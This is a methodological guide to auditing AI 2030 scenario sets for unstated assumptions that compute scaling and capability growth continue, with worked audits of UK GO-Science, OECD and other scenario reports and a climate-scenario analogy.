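The capability floor is the least capable AI in any of the scenarios at the end date. In the floor test, the auditor compares it with the best systems that existed when the authors finished writing. If they match, the set doesn't depend on further technical progress, since offices could spend years adopting existing systems. If the floor is higher, every scenario requires further technical progress.

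The ministry's floor is the week-long project, which appears in both Drizzle and Frost. A working week is 40 hours, and the best time horizon in February 2026 was about 12 hours, according to the METR figure that GO-Science used. The gap is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{40}{12}\right) \approx 1.7 \text{ doublings}$$

which takes about five months if horizons double every three months, and a year if they double every seven. Even the ministry's least eventful futures therefore need AI to keep improving for a while after publication.

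The gap could be anywhere from half a doubling to three doublings, because the robustness check of METR's data is consistent with a true horizon of 5 to 28 hours. METR's figure also describes software tasks that a model completes half the time, whereas the ministry has office projects in mind and seems to expect agents to finish them. That probably makes the real gap wider.

Climate researchers have made a similar comparison. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, used reference scenarios that contained no climate policy. Policymakers treated the emissions above a safe level in these scenarios as the amount that policy had to cut. Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008) argued in *Dangerous assumptions*, a commentary in Nature, that this made the amount look much too small, because the scenarios already assumed much technical progress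 that nobody had yet made.

They measured it with a frozen-technology baseline. They supposed that the world would meet all its energy needs up to 2100 with the technology of 1990, and added up the emissions. If $F$ is that total, $R$ is the total in a reference scenario and $T$ is the total that the climate target allows, then

$$\text{built-in share} = \frac{F - R}{F - T}$$

For the median scenario, stabilising carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million meant cutting 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon from the frozen baseline. The scenario included an assumption that 77% of this cut, or about 1,550 billion tonnes, would happen without any climate policy, leaving 23% for policy. Every scenario had an assumption of this kind, with the built-in share ranging from 57% to 96%, so planners could not have discovered it by comparing the scenarios with one another.

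The same arithmetic works for the ministry, with doublings in place of tonnes. The month-long projects in Landslide, the fastest scenario, take about 170 working hours, which is 3.8 doublings above the 12-hour starting point. The week-long projects in the slowest scenario are 1.7 doublings above it. So the slowest scenario includes about 45% of the progress in the fastest.

Nature printed mixed replies to the commentary a month later, and five of them appear in *「危険な想定」の要約* (2008), from Nature Digest, the journal's Japanese edition. Christopher Field of the Carnegie Institution thought the assumption was neither hidden nor unreasonable, since energy intensity (energy use per unit of economic output) had improved steadily for decades before 2000. Four researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research objected that technology was very unlikely to stop improving. They wrote that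 energy intensity had fallen by 1.1% a year for 30 years, while three quarters of the scenarios the IPCC had assessed assumed only 0.6%. Joseph Romm of the Center for American Progress argued that some of the scenarios effectively included energy-efficiency and clean-energy policies, so the cuts in them were hardly spontaneous.

Others were more sympathetic. Richard Richels, Richard Tol and Gary Yohe wrote that experts knew about the built-in progress but the public probably did not. Vaclav Smil thought the situation was even worse than the commentary suggested and dismissed long-range energy forecasts as fairy tales.

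None of the five offered a different figure for the built-in share. They mostly disagreed about whether it was reasonable to expect the progress, and the Potsdam group's 30-year record is a good argument that it was. But a planner still needs to know that 77% of the work depends on that progress. Likewise, "frozen AI" would be a bad forecast but is the right baseline for measuring how much AI progress a scenario depends on.

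### Supposing that a claim is false

The negation test shows which conclusions depend on which claim. The auditor supposes that one of the five claims fails on the publication date, reads the set, and marks each sentence that would no longer be supported. The auditor then repeats this for each of the other four claims.

Intelligence analysts have a similar routine called the key assumptions check. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, defines it as a systematic effort to make an analyst's assumptions explicit and question them. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the method, analysts write down their current conclusion where everyone can see it, list all the premises, "stated and unstated", that must be true for it to hold, and then challenge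 each one. Assumption-based planning is a related method for testing plans.

Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that particular techniques of this kind work, although in their small pilot study, intelligence papers that used them covered a broader range of outcomes than papers that did not. They also warn that the techniques are unlikely to help once they become box-checking. An AI audit is especially prone to this because it begins with a fixed list of five claims. The list saves time, but an auditor who only works through it will miss other assumptions, such as the ministry's belief that firms will trust AI agents with a month's work.

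For the ministry's set, the test gives these results, if time horizons double every seven months while all five claims hold:

| Claim that fails in March 2026 | Sentences that lose their support | Sentences that keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 1, 4, 6, 9 |
| Inputs keep buying capability | 2 to 8 | 1, 9, 10 |
| The same methods carry progress | 2 to 8, until somebody invents a new method | 1, 9, 10 |
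| Efficiency gains go on | 1, 2, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| Nobody halts it | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 3, 8, 9 |

Some of these entries had to be calculated. If inputs stop growing but efficiency keeps improving, effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year instead of about 11-fold. If time horizons keep pace with effective compute, progress slows to a little over 40% of its former speed. Week-long projects then arrive in 2028, early enough for Drizzle, but month-long projects arrive in 2031, two years later than Landslide requires. If horizons double every three months instead, month-long projects still arrive early enough for Landslide.

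If somebody halted all work on AI in March 2026, the sentence about three dominant companies would still be true, but the reason would change. Competitors would not be allowed to catch up, whereas in the original scenario they can't afford to.

The yearly count of firms using AI is still justified in every row, so the ministry could start it right away. None of the rows supports the retraining scheme. It might still be a good idea, since even the AI of March 2026 could replace many clerks as it spreads, but the ministry would need a different argument for it because the only job losses in its scenarios come from agents that did not yet exist.

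Before marking a sentence as unsupported, the auditor must decide what support it needed. The ministry never wrote the missing premise down, so the auditor has a lot of freedom in choosing one. Philosophers call an argument with a missing premise an enthymeme and have long debated how to complete one fairly.

Logical validity is too easy a standard for choosing the missing premise. *Charity and the Reiteration Problem* gives the example of someone who argues that violets are blue because roses are red. Adding the premise "if roses are red, violets are blue" makes the argument valid but no better. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst called this bare conditional the logical minimum. They preferred the pragmatic optimum, which is the more informative premise that best fits the context and what the speaker has said. They conceded that the two sometimes coincide, and *Hidden Premises, Hidden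 Treasures?* (2010) criticises their account partly for that reason. *Enthymemes* (2010) disputes what it calls the most popular rule, which is to repair the argument with the smallest possible change.

A workable rule for an audit is to supply the weakest informative premise that makes the conclusion follow and that the author would accept. For Drizzle's week-long projects, the premise "If agents manage 12 hours in 2026, they will manage a week by 2030" makes the conclusion follow but explains nothing. "AI will match people at everything by 2030" is much stronger than necessary. "Developers will find some way to lengthen time horizons by another 1.7 doublings before 2030" is about right, and the ministry could hardly object to it.

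An auditor can also be too generous when supplying a missing premise. *Argumentation Schemes and Enthymemes* notes that charity towards a weak argument tends to produce a straw man, because the critic then examines an argument that nobody made. If no modest premise will support a conclusion, the auditor should record the conclusion as unsupported.

An auditor who has found several premises can decide which to worry about by using a planning technique described in *Assumption Surfacing*. The auditor compares each assumption with its opposite, drops those where the difference would hardly matter, and rates the rest by impact and plausibility. The most serious assumptions are those rated high on both, because people rely most on the assumptions they find easiest to believe.

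### Dates, links and citations

The date test applies to any scenario in which scaling fails. In Frost, the ministry's scenario for a halt, the ban comes only in 2029. At fourfold annual growth, compute has by then grown 64-fold since publication, only a factor of four short of the 256-fold growth it would have reached over the full four years. The ban also comes too late to affect the retraining scheme, which has to be finished the same year. To decide whether to start retraining, the ministry needs a scenario in which scaling stops in 2027, and it has none.

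In the link test, the auditor looks for social or political conclusions that rest on high compute costs. Authors often present these as separate findings. For example, a scenario may have a few firms dominating the market, small countries depending on large ones, or export controls on chips giving one government power over another. Each of these conclusions requires training to stay expensive.

The ministry's three dominant companies are an example. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year and chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, the cost of matching any given model falls about 4.2-fold a year. A model that cost $1 billion to train in 2026 would cost about $14 million to match in 2029, which plenty of firms could afford. The three companies stay dominant only if the leading models keep improving and customers will still pay for the extra capability. The price cap therefore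 depends on inputs continuing to grow and continuing to make models more capable, though the ministry's sentence about the cap mentions neither condition.

The citation test begins by checking where each claim comes from. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) tells analysts to ask whether information is first-, second- or third-hand, and recommends periodic reviews to "prevent assumptions or weak judgments from becoming fact over time". It also warns of circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but share a single source. AI scenarios are prone to this. For example, three think tanks that cite METR for the same trend provide only one piece of evidence for it.

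After tracing a trend to its source, the auditor asks what kept it going. The ministry's fourfold annual growth in compute came from developers spending more each year on better chips. If chips keep improving at the same rate, four more years of this growth would require spending on a training run to rise about 52-fold, for example from $1 billion to $52 billion. The technology trend in the annex is therefore largely a prediction that investors will fund this spending.

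Sometimes the premise shows only in a citation. An author may cite METR for the claim that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and never mention compute. But developers multiplied their compute throughout the years METR measured. Anyone who extends the trend to 2030 assumes that developers will keep doing so or that something else will make up the difference.

### Recording the results

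The auditor gives each of the five claims one of five marks:

- Absent: the set needs the claim, and nothing in it touches on the claim.
- Implied: no sentence states the claim, but at least one makes sense only if the authors believe it.
- Stated in an annex: the authors state it, but only in an annex, footnote or separate method paper.
- Stated as fixed in the main text: the authors state it where an ordinary reader will see it, and it holds in every scenario.
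- Varied between scenarios: it holds in at least one scenario and fails in another.

If a claim qualifies for several marks, the auditor records the one furthest down the list. If the set does not need the claim, the auditor writes "not needed". The scale is original to this reference, and nobody has tested it on many documents.

| Claim | Mark for the ministry's set | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | Stated in an annex | Sentence 10 gives fourfold growth a year |
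| Inputs keep buying capability | Implied | Governments in sentence 5 would hardly ban larger models that were no more capable |
| The same methods carry progress | Absent | The ministry wrote nothing about architecture or methods |
| Efficiency gains go on | Stated as fixed in the main text | Sentence 1 promises them in every future |
| Nobody halts it | Varied between scenarios, from 2029 | Governments impose a ban in Frost only |

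Frost's ban also stops inputs from growing, so the top row could arguably be marked "varied" as well. The rule is to record a failure under its cause, which in Frost is a political decision. The record should include the ban's date because, with "varied" alone, the ministry would get the same credit for a ban in 2029 as for one in 2026.

### How audits go wrong

Field's objection to the climate commentary is a warning to auditors, because it is easy to call a declared premise hidden. The ministry wrote "assumes" in its annex, so one can fairly complain that an annex is a poor place for the assumption, but not that the ministry concealed it. Authors who write "if current trends continue" in the main text have also declared the condition, even if they never return to it.

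An auditor who reads only the summary will often miss assumptions that are stated elsewhere. Pielke and colleagues reported that the IPCC's working group on mitigation discussed the built-in reductions briefly in its full report but left them out of its Summary for Policymakers. An auditor who read only that summary would have marked the assumption as absent, when "stated in an annex" is much closer.

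Critics are more likely to supply a premise that is too strong. Drizzle needs perhaps a year or two of further progress, which is far short of AGI. Claiming that the ministry assumes AGI by 2030, and then quoting the AAAI survey against that premise, does not weaken the ministry's argument.

Hindsight is harder to guard against, because an auditor working in late 2026 knows that AI improved quickly after 2023 and may excuse a 2023 author who assumed it would without saying so. The floor test should therefore use only systems that were public when the authors finalized their text. That can be more than a year before publication, as it was for GO-Science's first set.

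Hindsight can be unreliable, as the later history of the climate dispute shows. In 2008 the recent data supported the critics, because energy intensity and carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emissions per unit of energy) had both risen between 2000 and 2005. All the scenarios had energy intensity falling over the decade, and most had carbon intensity falling too. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2008), in *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?*, questioned whether this proved that the long-term trend had reversed. Two years later, van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *What do near-term observations tell us about long-term developments*, used historical emissions to show that a few years of data are a very poor guide to the long run.

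The trend then reversed. *Dangerous Assumptions Revisited* (Gilligan, 2018) compared global emissions since 2005 with RCP 4.5, a moderate climate-policy pathway, and found that the world was decarbonising almost as fast as the pathway implied. *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020), which Pielke co-wrote, checked two later sets of IPCC baselines against the years 2005 to 2017. Global energy intensity had moved about as projected, but emissions had grown more slowly than in 83% of the baselines in one set, mainly because economies had grown more slowly than the modellers expected.

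These scenarios were newer than those in the 2008 dispute, and some countries had climate policies by then, so the data do not prove that the improvement was spontaneous. Still, an auditor who judged the assumption by recent events would probably have called it false in 2005 and roughly true in 2017, even though the scenarios from 2000 depended on it just as heavily in both years.

### Checking whether two readers agree

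Marking a claim "absent" rather than "implied" is a judgement, and another reader might decide differently. To find out how often this happens, two people can audit the same sets separately and compare their marks before they discuss them. Suppose that they mark the five claims in four sets, which gives 20 judgements:

| Reader A ↓ / Reader B → | Absent | Implied | Annex | Fixed | Varied | Total |
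|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Implied | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Annex | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Varied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

They agree on the 14 judgements along the diagonal, or 70%. Some of that is luck. Reader A chose "absent" for 6 of the 20 and Reader B for 5, so two people marking at random in those proportions would both choose "absent" $6/20 \times 5/20 = 7.5\%$ of the time. Adding up the same product for all five marks gives 21.75%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

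$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.2175}{1 - 0.2175} \approx 0.62$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Development of a questionnaire to evaluate practitioners’ confidence and knowledge*, a study of kidney care, lists values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement.

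Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad, although confusing "absent" with "implied" is a much smaller error than confusing "absent" with "varied". A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. With five marks in order, a simple choice of weight is

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|i - j|}{4}$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the positions of the two readers' marks on the scale. *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* gives the general method, which multiplies each cell by its weight before working out $p_a$ and $p_e$. For this table they become 0.90 and 0.616, and the weighted kappa is 0.74. This treats the five marks as equally spaced, which is debatable, so it is better to report both values.

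With only 20 judgements, a rough 95% interval for the plain kappa runs from 0.36 to 0.87, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". Kappa is also highly sensitive to lopsided data, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out. Suppose that both readers mark 18 of the 20 claims "absent" and disagree on the other two, with each reader marking one "implied" and the other "absent". They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. This could easily happen with a batch of scenario sets whose authors all ignored the premise. *Assessing human–nature connection*, in which two assessors tried out an audit tool for wetlands, reports percentage agreement alongside kappa because percentage agreement tends to overstate reliability and kappa tends to understate it.

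The individual disagreements are often more useful than the score. Three of the six disagreements in this table are between "absent" and "implied", so the readers should compare the sentences they relied on and tighten the definition of "implied" before they mark anything else. High agreement does not show that the marks are right, because two readers who both take scaling for granted may overlook the same premise. At least one reader should therefore be someone who doubts that scaling will continue.

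## Worked audit: the UK government's AI 2030 scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built scenarios for AI in 2030 in both 2023 and 2026, for the same readers and by much the same method, so an auditor can see which assumptions changed as AI improved. Both editions mention the premise that scaling continues in the main text, and both include a future in which progress slows. The weaknesses are that progress in that future doesn't slow enough and, in the second edition, that it slows too late.

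The first edition, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), began as quick work for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. GO-Science dated it January 2024 and published it in April 2025. The second edition came out in June 2026. GO-Science hopes that all of government will use it as a shared baseline, so its assumptions are likely to appear in many departments' plans.

### Compute as a question of ownership

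More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government helped with the first edition. The team listed 27 smaller uncertainties and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, ownership and constraints, safety, use, and geopolitics. It then narrowed the 32 possible combinations to five scenarios and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

The team classed shortages of chips and data under ownership, so it could combine them with any level of capability. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips in 2025 and the big companies slow down. Open-source developers, forced to work with less computing power, invent a new kind of system that scores 5 for capability. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a worldwide shortage of data centres pushes companies towards narrower systems, which score 4. AI Disappoints is the only scenario that combines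 a shortage, in this case of high-quality data, with little progress.

Scarcity might make researchers more inventive, but two out of three is a high proportion. The grouping also produced an inconsistency in Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scores 5 for open access. The office's definition of that extreme includes an unconstrained supply of chips, but in the story the supply is constrained.

For the second edition, GO-Science moved constraints into the capability uncertainty because they had "a more direct correlation" with it. This was an improvement, because a shortage of compute now slows AI in both slow scenarios, as the evidence on scaling suggests it would.

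### What the office treated as certain in 2023

The first edition lists a few drivers that GO-Science considered more certain than the rest. The first is that frontier models will get more capable "over the next few years". GO-Science reasoned that bigger models had generally been better, and that industry experts expected the next generation to use about ten times as much compute. Some experts worried about shortages or about the scaling laws coming to an end, but GO-Science did not expect either to matter immediately. It told readers to assume the listed drivers in the background of all five scenarios, even where a narrative did not mention them.

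The premise, which turned out to be right, is stated very plainly in the main text, with reasons. It covers only a few years, which leaves room for capability to be a critical uncertainty by 2030.

In the evidence chapter, the office was more doubtful about the longer run. It questioned whether compute could keep growing exponentially, given the cost, the energy use and the concentration of advanced chip-making in Taiwan. It reported estimates that good text could run out as early as 2026, and research suggesting that models trained on the output of other models get worse. It also noted that many experts did not expect artificial general intelligence soon, or without new model architectures.

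The scenarios reflect that last doubt. The two that score 5 for capability both depend on a new architecture. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a breakthrough in 2025 ends worries that the scaling laws are reaching their limit. A reader in 2023 who thought bigger language models would never be enough could have accepted both scenarios.

That reader would object to more in the second edition. In its three faster scenarios, progress comes from scaling existing architectures, more efficient algorithms and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out plans. AI that does AI research also contributes in the fastest one. GO-Science does say that general intelligence could arrive well after 2030 if current systems turn out to have fundamental limits, but it does so in an annex. The 2026 scenarios therefore depend more than the 2023 ones on the assumption that the same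 methods will keep producing progress. This is defensible, since those methods had done so well in between, but GO-Science does not point out the change.

### From AI Disappoints to Slow Burn

AI Disappoints set a very low floor by assuming that AI would progress only a little in about six years. In the scenario, the systems of 2030 still get facts wrong, struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close human oversight, and only a few organisations have managed to put semi-autonomous agents to work. The best public model in autumn 2023 was GPT-4, and agents built on it often got stuck in loops. A department that tested a plan against AI Disappoints would have learned how the plan coped with almost no progress.

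The scenario went out of date quickly. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models by the time the office published it, and by February 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about 12 hours. AI in 2026 was better than what the scenario described for 2030, so the office had to replace the scenario with a new one, called Slow Burn.

| | AI Disappoints (2023) | Slow Burn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
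| When progress slows | During the 2020s | After 2028 |
| Why | Stubborn errors, poor output, too little good data | Too little compute, limits of current architectures, poor data for specialised work |
| What AI can do in 2030 | Drafts text but makes mistakes, fails at complex reasoning | Writes nearly all code, beats experts where answers are easy to check |
| What happens to investment | Investors leave for fusion and quantum computing | Markets fall in 2028 and have mostly recovered by 2030 |
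| Capability score | 1 | 1 |
| Access score | 1 | 3 (the office's own comparison gives 2) |
| Adoption score | 2 | 1 |

GO-Science says AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the most advanced capabilities take longer to arrive, because companies could find new ways to turn existing systems into products. This is a judgement about likelihood, which GO-Science puts outside the scope of the work.

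The argument also supports a different scenario better than the one the office wrote. If companies can do a lot with existing systems, a scenario could keep models roughly as they were in June 2026 and describe organisations spending four years learning to use them. Adoption would have plenty of room to grow, since the same report found that only about one UK firm in four uses AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. In Slow Burn, by contrast, AI improves for another two years or more before progress slows.

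The capability scores make this hard to notice. The table pairs each scenario with its nearest equivalent.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | 2026 scenario | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Augmented Growth (a replacement with new themes) | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 |
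| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 |

The average score fell from 3.6 in 2023 to 2.6 in 2026, but the scale had changed. In 2023, the bottom of the scale meant gradual improvement in systems that respond when someone prompts them, whereas in 2026 a score of 1 means AI that is substantially more capable than that year's systems. The AI in the 2023 scenario "Wild West" scored 3 for things like convincing fake video, while the AI in the 2026 scenario "Open Frontier" scores 1 and can run a cyberattack that lasts for weeks. GO-Science tells readers to interpret the scores relative to the present, which is reasonable, but anyone who compares the two sets of scores directly will wrongly conclude that the office now expects less of AI.

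### Why "after 2028" is late

The second edition has two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where the first had one. In both scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. The causes in Slow Burn are a lack of compute, the limits of current architectures and poor data, while in Open Frontier a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

If "after 2028" means from the end of that year, even the slowest scenarios include two and a half years of undiminished growth after publication. If compute for leading models grows fourfold a year, it will increase 32-fold in that time, compared with 512-fold by the end of 2030 if nothing slows. The slowest scenarios therefore still include five of the nine doublings. A minister deciding in 2027 whether to reorganise a public service around AI agents would find no scenario in the set in which progress had already slowed.

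The first edition was better in this respect, because its shortages of chips and data centres begin in 2025, within about two years of the workshops.

The date is also hard to reconcile with the AI that the slow scenarios describe. According to an annex, those systems can do tasks that take an experienced person days, in fields where answers are easy to check. The starting point is the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026. If horizons double every seven months, models reach a 40-hour working week in early 2027. By the end of 2028, 34 months after the starting point, they reach

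$$12 \times 2^{34/7} \approx 350 \text{ hours}$$

That is about two months of work. In Augmented Growth, where progress never slows, AI does tasks of "a month or longer". If horizons double every three months, they reach about 15 years of work by the end of 2028. On these numbers, progress in Slow Burn must slow well before 2028.

GO-Science may have a stricter standard in mind. The 12-hour figure allows for failure half the time, which few employers would accept. If models in February 2026 could be relied on for tasks of about 80 minutes, doubling every seven months would bring them to tasks that take a working week by the end of 2028, and the scenario would be consistent. GO-Science also says that it did not simply extrapolate from METR's measure or any other single benchmark. But without a stated standard, a planner in 2027 will struggle to tell whether AI is following Slow Burn or one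 of the faster scenarios.

The second edition also gives two rates of progress. The METR figures in the introduction imply that time horizons double about every three months, while Annex B, which sets out the evidence, cites older research that found about seven months. At the slower rate, the 4-minute horizon of March 2024 would have grown to only about 39 minutes by February 2026. The office does not mention the difference, although it matters more to a forecast for 2030 than almost anything else in the annex.

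### Forty pages between the finding and its conditions

The first key finding of the second edition is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase" (p. 7 of GO-Science's printed version). The foreword is just as definite that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, directly after a warning that scenarios are not predictions.

The conditions are in Annex B, which begins on page 47. In section 1.9, GO-Science lists its assumptions for the scenarios with higher adoption and more job losses. It assumes that global investment in computing infrastructure speeds up, the total power of the world's AI chips keeps growing exponentially, and developers keep making exponential gains in pretraining efficiency. It also assumes that using AI for a job becomes much cheaper than employing a person. GO-Science calls these assumptions highly uncertain and recommends modelling them further.

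This candid statement covers two of the five claims more or less directly, the growth of inputs and the gains in efficiency, but it gives no rates. Over four and a half years, exponential growth could multiply the stock of chips by 1.5, at 10% a year, or by about 60, at 2.5-fold a year. The office also doesn't say which scenarios it means. Transformation Economy and Take-Off clearly qualify, with scores of 4 or 5 for both adoption and job losses. Augmented Growth scores 4 for adoption but only 2 for job losses, so readers have to guess whether it is included.

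The efficiency assumption is about pretraining, but according to the same annex, the largest recent improvements came from post-training. If that is still true in 2029, the office will have stated an assumption about the less important source of improvement.

Some figures in the annex also need checking. The office reports that the performance of leading chip clusters has doubled every ten months since 2020, and that in line with this trend, clusters will be up to 20 times more powerful by 2028 than "today's". At that rate, performance would double three times between June 2026 and the end of 2028, an eightfold increase. A 20-fold increase would take about 43 months, so the figure fits the trend only if "today" was around the middle of 2025. The office probably kept a figure from an older source without adjusting it. Anyone who copies it into a departmental plan will overstate the growth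 by a factor of 2.5.

Citing a 2025 paper by Whitfill and colleagues, the office concedes elsewhere in the annex that much of the growth in time horizons may be due to growth in compute, so progress may slow if compute growth does. This is close to a full statement of the continuation premise, and ministers would have been more likely to see it next to the key finding.

### What would still hold if progress stopped

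Most of the second edition's seven key findings would still be useful if the leading models had stopped improving on the day it came out. GO-Science expected that cyberattacks and dependence on AI could do serious harm without dramatic improvements in capability, and that routine tasks would change even if AI stayed relatively weak. It also expected adoption to keep rising, which seems a safe expectation with three quarters of UK firms not yet using AI. Even the finding about capability would partly hold, because GO-Science allowed for gains from better use of existing systems.

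The finding that a few large companies will go on dominating the frontier is more fragile. They dominate because leading models are expensive to train and customers want the newest one. If progress stalled, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have time to catch up. Experts at the 2023 workshops thought so, and the office repeats the point in its 2026 annex. Open-weight developers also catch up in the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier by 2030, so this key finding is false in one of the five scenarios. That doesn't contradict the office's claim that its findings recur in "most or all futures", but the office does not mention the exception beside the finding.

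A department considering whether to pay for British AI infrastructure would draw quite different conclusions from Transformation Economy and Open Frontier, partly because the two scenarios differ on whether the supply of compute keeps growing. In Transformation Economy, only two US companies can afford the training runs that leading systems require, profits flow out of the UK, and the government has little leverage. In Open Frontier, countries like the UK depend less on the US, and the worry is that Chinese systems have become the standard in most regions.

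### How the health department raised the floor

The second edition includes a case study of how the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) adapted the scenarios. The department kept the framework but "treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption rather than a variable". It reasoned that advanced AI would exist regardless, and that the strategic question was how the UK would deploy and govern it. It then selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, noted that all three assume advanced AI, and extended each further into the future.

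The premise became firmer at each step. In 2023, the office was confident about the next few years. By 2026, it had a key finding about 2030, with the conditions in an annex. DHSC then openly removed the slow scenarios, which raised its lowest capability level from 1 to 3. In the least capable scenario that remained, AI could do most of a remote worker's tasks.

The two scenarios that it dropped are unusually relevant to hospitals because a plan to save staff time with AI would be most likely to fail in them. In both, job losses in health are limited, and public attitudes discourage some uses of AI in healthcare. Open Frontier also has frequent AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, which a health service might want to prepare for regardless of how frontier AI develops.

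The department's choice is defensible because it wanted to find out where the system would break under pressure, and extreme scenarios are good for that. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the scenarios were credible and complete. But GO-Science presents the exercise as an example of how to apply its framework, with no warning about leaving out the slow futures, so other departments may well leave them out too.

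### The case for GO-Science's approach

The floor of a scenario set, meaning its lowest level of AI capability, has to rise as real systems improve. By 2026, AI Disappoints could no longer happen unless people somehow lost the use of systems they already had, and an impossible scenario is of no use. The office applied the same rule to its other scales, so even a score of 1 for adoption means widespread use, because AI had already spread so far. A low floor has also already failed once, since real systems passed the 2023 one after barely two years.

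This justifies raising the floor to the 2026 level. It is a weaker argument for raising it substantially higher, and it does not explain the choice of 2028.

GO-Science also listed the second edition's limitations in the main text. These include the possibilities that compute, data and energy will constrain the use of AI in many futures, and that laws and organisational habits will slow the spread of highly capable AI. The first edition included "wildcards", unlikely events to test plans against. In one of them, companies use patents to restrict access to their inventions, and growth slows.

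The most useful tool in the second edition is a set of three kinds of shock. One kind covers "things we expect to continue" that then do not, which would include a failure of scaling. The office's own example is that big technology companies might fall behind the frontier. A department could easily write another, such as "we expect compute for leading models to keep growing, but what if it stops in 2027?", and test every scenario in the set against it. This would make up for much of what the two slow scenarios lack, but only if somebody in the department thinks of it, and people who regard growth in compute as settled are the least likely to do so.

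### The marks

The table uses the five-mark recording scale and gives a date wherever a claim fails in one of the scenarios.

| Claim | 2023 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs keep growing | Varied, from 2025: chips or data centres run short in two scenarios | Varied, after 2028: compute runs short in both slow scenarios |
| Inputs keep buying capability | Varied, during the 2020s: AI Disappoints has stubborn errors and poor output | Stated as fixed in the main text: the faster scenarios credit scaling, and the slow ones blame a lack of compute |
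| The same methods carry progress | Varied, from 2025: both top scenarios need a new architecture | Varied, after 2028: current architectures reach their limits in Slow Burn |
| Efficiency gains go on | Varied, though only just: new systems need less compute in one scenario, and research on efficiency is limited in another | Stated as fixed in the main text: the faster scenarios credit efficient algorithms, and none has the gains stop |
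| Nobody halts it | Implied: the office was almost certain that AI would improve | Stated in an annex: section 1.9 |

The second row was the hardest to mark. If current architectures have reached their limits, extra compute helps little, so one could mark the claim "varied" in 2026 as well. The table records each failure under its cause, which in Slow Burn is the architecture. The mark for efficiency in 2026 is generous, because neither slow scenario describes algorithmic progress or a lack of it.

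The last row needs explaining because both editions deliberately leave out UK government policy. They could still have included a halt by another government or by a company. The 2023 edition mentions that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, but none of its scenario summaries includes a pause. In the 2026 annex, GO-Science assumes in every scenario that regulation, major policy interventions and public backlash have not prevented the outcomes it describes. That list does not include a company stopping its own training, which OpenAI did two months later.

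## Worked audit: the OECD, the Centre for Future Generations and the World Economic Forum

The OECD, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and the World Economic Forum all allow for slow progress in AI, but they differ in how well they explain what would cause it. The OECD covers every part of the premise that scaling continues, but it groups so many causes of a stall together that a planner can't tell which one to watch for. CFG opens each scenario with a list of assumptions, though one list contradicts its own figures for compute. The Forum varies the speed of AI progress without explaining why it would be fast or slow.

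### Where the causes appear

In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues sort scenarios for AI in 2030 into four classes: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Each class has a passage on how the world might reach it. They describe scaling laws as trends in past data, "not immutable rules".

The passage for Progress Stalls lists many possible causes. Bigger models or more reasoning training might stop producing gains. Developers might run short of compute or data, or investors might pull out. New inventions on the scale of the transformer might not arrive. The public might turn cautious, or a government might stall development, deliberately or by accident. Each of the five claims in the continuation premise can therefore fail within this one class.

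The drawback is that one description covers very different futures. Progress could restart quickly after a technical ceiling if the data centres are still there, but not if investors have stopped paying for them. A ministry would watch for different warning signs in the two cases and plan differently for a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a technical stall could coincide with high investment, but they don't develop either version. They add eight variants to the four classes, with names like Simple Robots and Forgetful AI, but these all differ in what AI can do, and none was written to separate one cause of a slowdown from another.

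Their two historical comparisons for a slowdown are also both about technology. One is the plateau in aircraft speeds, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cited, and the other is the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. Nuclear power would have been a useful third example, because it stagnated in many countries due to its cost and public opposition.

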